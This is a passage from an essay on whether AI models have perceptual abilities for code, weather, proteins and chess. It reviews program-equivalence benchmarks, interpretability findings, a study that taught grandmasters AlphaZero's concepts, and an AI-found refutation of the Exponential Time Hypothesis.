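In early 2025, language models were far from having such a sense. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could tell if two programs were equivalent, using 2,400 pairs, half of them equivalent. One example pairs a recursive Fibonacci program with an iterative one. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. Models scored highest, up to 91.2%, when only the names of variables differed. In the two hardest categories, the top scores were 62.3% and 68.8%.

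The models tended to call programs different if their structure had changed a lot, which suggests that they relied on appearance. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) also found the opposite error. GPT-4o and three small open models were almost always right about two identical copies of a program, but they did much worse after a few edits, often failing to notice that similar-looking programs now behaved differently.

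Newer models do much better when they can reason in writing. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five edits to short Python programs, at most one of which changed what the program did. They asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, whether the two versions behaved the same and, if not, which edit was responsible. They compared its accuracy with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

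| Edits | Equivalent? No reasoning prompt | Equivalent? Reasoning prompt | Which edit? No reasoning prompt | Which edit? Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 99.6% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 79.3% | 99.3% | 18.2% | 91.3% |

Without the reasoning prompt, the model did well when there was one edit but got much worse as edits accumulated. With five edits, it identified the responsible one less than 25% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing at random among the four kinds that can change behaviour. If the model had perceived what the programs did, harmless edits should hardly have mattered, just as a chair looks almost the same colour when a lamp is moved. The model apparently had to work out the harder cases.

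The strongest models can also prove that programs are equivalent. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 100 pairs of programs in each of two small invented languages. Both languages used strange symbols, and the second also reversed the meaning of conditions, so a loop ran while its condition was false.

| Model | Correct verdict, ordinary conditions | Correct verdict, reversed conditions | Accepted proof, both languages |
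|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 83% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98% | 96% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91% | 66% | 40.5% |

Every pair in this test was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored perfectly on verdicts. The proofs are therefore better evidence, although the software that checked them followed loops for only a limited number of repetitions and filled in some steps that the models had left as assumptions.

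One pair of programs calculated a row of an image of the Mandelbrot fractal. Opus correctly judged them equivalent, but its explanation wrongly claimed that two variables had the same values in both programs at the start of each pass through the outer loop. One program resets these variables at the end of a pixel and the other at the start of the next, so between those resets a variable can be 0 in the first program and 5 in the second. When Opus had to write a formal proof and could refine it in stages, it found the correct relation between the two programs. With feedback from the checker, its overall success rate rose from 54.5% to 97.5%.

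The best models of late 2026 are very good at recognising equivalent programs, at least in tests like these, but they use a lot of deliberate reasoning to do it. Wang and colleagues allowed most of them up to 128,000 tokens per answer. The tests also measure only whether a model can tell that programs give the same results, not whether it notices that one version of Fibonacci is thousands of times slower than another.

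### What do models represent when they read code?

A model might perceive more than it puts into its answers. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) measured how similar the internal activity of two open models was when each processed programs that solved the same problem in different programming languages, or that differed only in variable names. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activity for matching programs was most alike around layers 8 to 15. Information about grammar was hardest to read at layer 9, within that range. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed a similar pattern in its middle layers.

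Llama also had neurons that mattered mainly for one language. When the researchers disabled 315 neurons associated with Go, the model's success rate in Go fell from 34.8% to 4.3%, but it did as well as before in Java. The models thus seem to separate what a program does from the language it is written in, as we would expect of a sense for code. But two programs for the same problem usually share a topic as well as behaviour. A harder test would be whether the middle layers put the recursive Fibonacci program closer to the iterative one than to a recursive program with a small but serious bug.

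A model's internal states also carry information about whether code works. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded the internal states of two models during more than 22,000 attempts to fix or extend real software, then trained simple classifiers to predict from these states whether the current code would pass its tests. Given one state where the code passed and one where it failed, the best classifier would pick the passing one 83% of the time. Classifiers could also predict the results of future edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead.

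This resembles a programmer's feeling that something is wrong before they can say what. But the internal states also contain information about the task and earlier test results. A classifier could do fairly well by recognising a hard task, or an agent that had already failed tests, without perceiving the code itself.

These abilities formed in training without anyone designing a module for code. Han and colleagues found that models use many of the same neurons for code as for arithmetic and logic, so they don't quite have the separate sense that Yudkowsky imagined. Their abilities may be closer to a well-read programmer's skill than to a new kind of vision.

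### Weather, proteins and DNA

Code is a modest test of the idea because people invented it and made it readable. Sotala speculated that designers could build new senses for other subjects that human senses are poorly suited to. One example is his hypothetical mind with a built-in weather simulation.

Networks now exist for several such subjects. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this to produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA.

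No biologist can look at a string of several hundred letters and see the shape of the protein, so these networks have an ability that unaided humans lack. By Yudkowsky's standard, though, they are more like Deep Blue than a sense, because they are not part of a mind that can think about what they detect. A language model that calls AlphaFold is using a tool, as a biologist does.

Researchers have begun to look inside these networks for things people could learn. In Evo 2, they found features that respond to the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that don't, though nobody had labelled these boundaries for the model. Elana Simon and James Zou found features in a protein model that matched known structures such as binding sites, and some that pointed to entries missing from a protein database. The researchers could understand this missing information once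 they had found it.

This method is best at finding concepts that people already have, because researchers can recognise and name them. Networks also contain many features that nobody has explained. Some may be noise. As with Chomsky's problems and mysteries, it is hard to tell which of the rest people will eventually understand.

### Can grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people a machine's concepts directly. They used AlphaZero, which was much stronger at chess than any human. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones, then kept the concepts that seemed new to human chess and that a second network could learn from example positions.

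Four grandmasters then each chose moves in positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, without any explanation in words. Finally, they chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study was small. Each player saw only about a dozen positions per stage, so the smallest gain was a single extra position. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear how much the players learned about particular concepts, since they may partly have learned to expect strange moves. Still, the result suggests that top players can quickly pick up at least some of what AlphaZero discovered.

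The result doesn't show that people could learn every concept AlphaZero has learned. Schut and colleagues chose concepts that another network could learn from examples, so any concept that humans can't learn is more likely to be among those they left out. AlphaZero's skill also depends partly on searching through many thousands of positions per move, which a human can't do even after learning all its concepts.

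### When people simplify a machine's proof

Mathematics offers a different test, because a proof sets out its reasoning for others to follow. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be met together. Each condition specifies whether each of three statements should be true or false, and is met if at least one of them matches. With n statements in total, there are 2^n combinations of true and false to try. According to the hypothesis, better methods could reduce the exponent by some factor, but it would always grow at least in proportion to n.

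OpenAI's system found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than that, and a computer-checked proof accompanied it. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input. Many researchers had relied on the hypothesis for more than twenty years, so human experts had missed this idea despite having good reasons to look for it.

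The proof was hard to follow only at first. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A checking program can confirm a proof that no human understands, so the computer check alone would be little evidence that people could learn the idea. The simpler proofs are much better evidence, because simplifying a proof usually requires seeing which parts of the argument matter. Some of the researchers may have had help from AI, though, which would make this weaker evidence of what people can do alone.

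The refutation shows that an AI can reach an important idea before humans do. That is a large practical advantage, but people could apparently learn the idea once the AI had it. The advantage is more like that of a brilliant colleague than like Sotala's gap between a mind with number and one without it. The system had learned from human mathematics and had to express its result in a form that a proof checker accepts, so it may have been unusually likely to produce something people could follow.

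AlphaZero is in one respect a better place to look for ideas that can't be taught, because it learned without human games and never had to explain its moves. But the only evidence for its concepts is how well it plays, so a grandmaster who fails to learn one may reasonably wonder whether it is a concept at all.

### What would a clear case look like?

To show that an AI has an idea humans can't be taught, researchers would first have to show that it has an idea at all. For example, if a network predicted which changes to a protein cause disease, and laboratory tests confirmed its predictions, researchers would look for a pattern in the network's activity that accounts for this success. They would then check that disabling the pattern removes this ability but leaves others intact.

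They would then have to show that the lessons are good enough. They could test this with a second network, as Schut and colleagues did. If this student network lacks the concept but can learn it from a set of examples, the examples contain enough information. One group of biologists would study the same examples, with the best explanations that people and AI systems could write, while a second group spent as long on unrelated examples. If the first group did no better than the second on new proteins after years of work, but the student network did well, the obstacle would probably lie in the human learners.

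The biologists should be allowed to use computers for calculation, but not to run the network and copy its answer, because that would require no understanding. The researchers would also have to try breaking the idea into smaller parts. A pattern that combined ten thousand weak influences might baffle everyone at first, and then turn out to follow from three or four principles that a student could learn in an afternoon.

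Neither the chess study nor the refutation of the hypothesis comes close to such a case, and in both, people learned at least part of what the machine had found. Researchers could first try adapting the chess method by picking out concepts that the second network learned easily and grandmasters did not, then testing whether the grandmasters still failed after a year of lessons.
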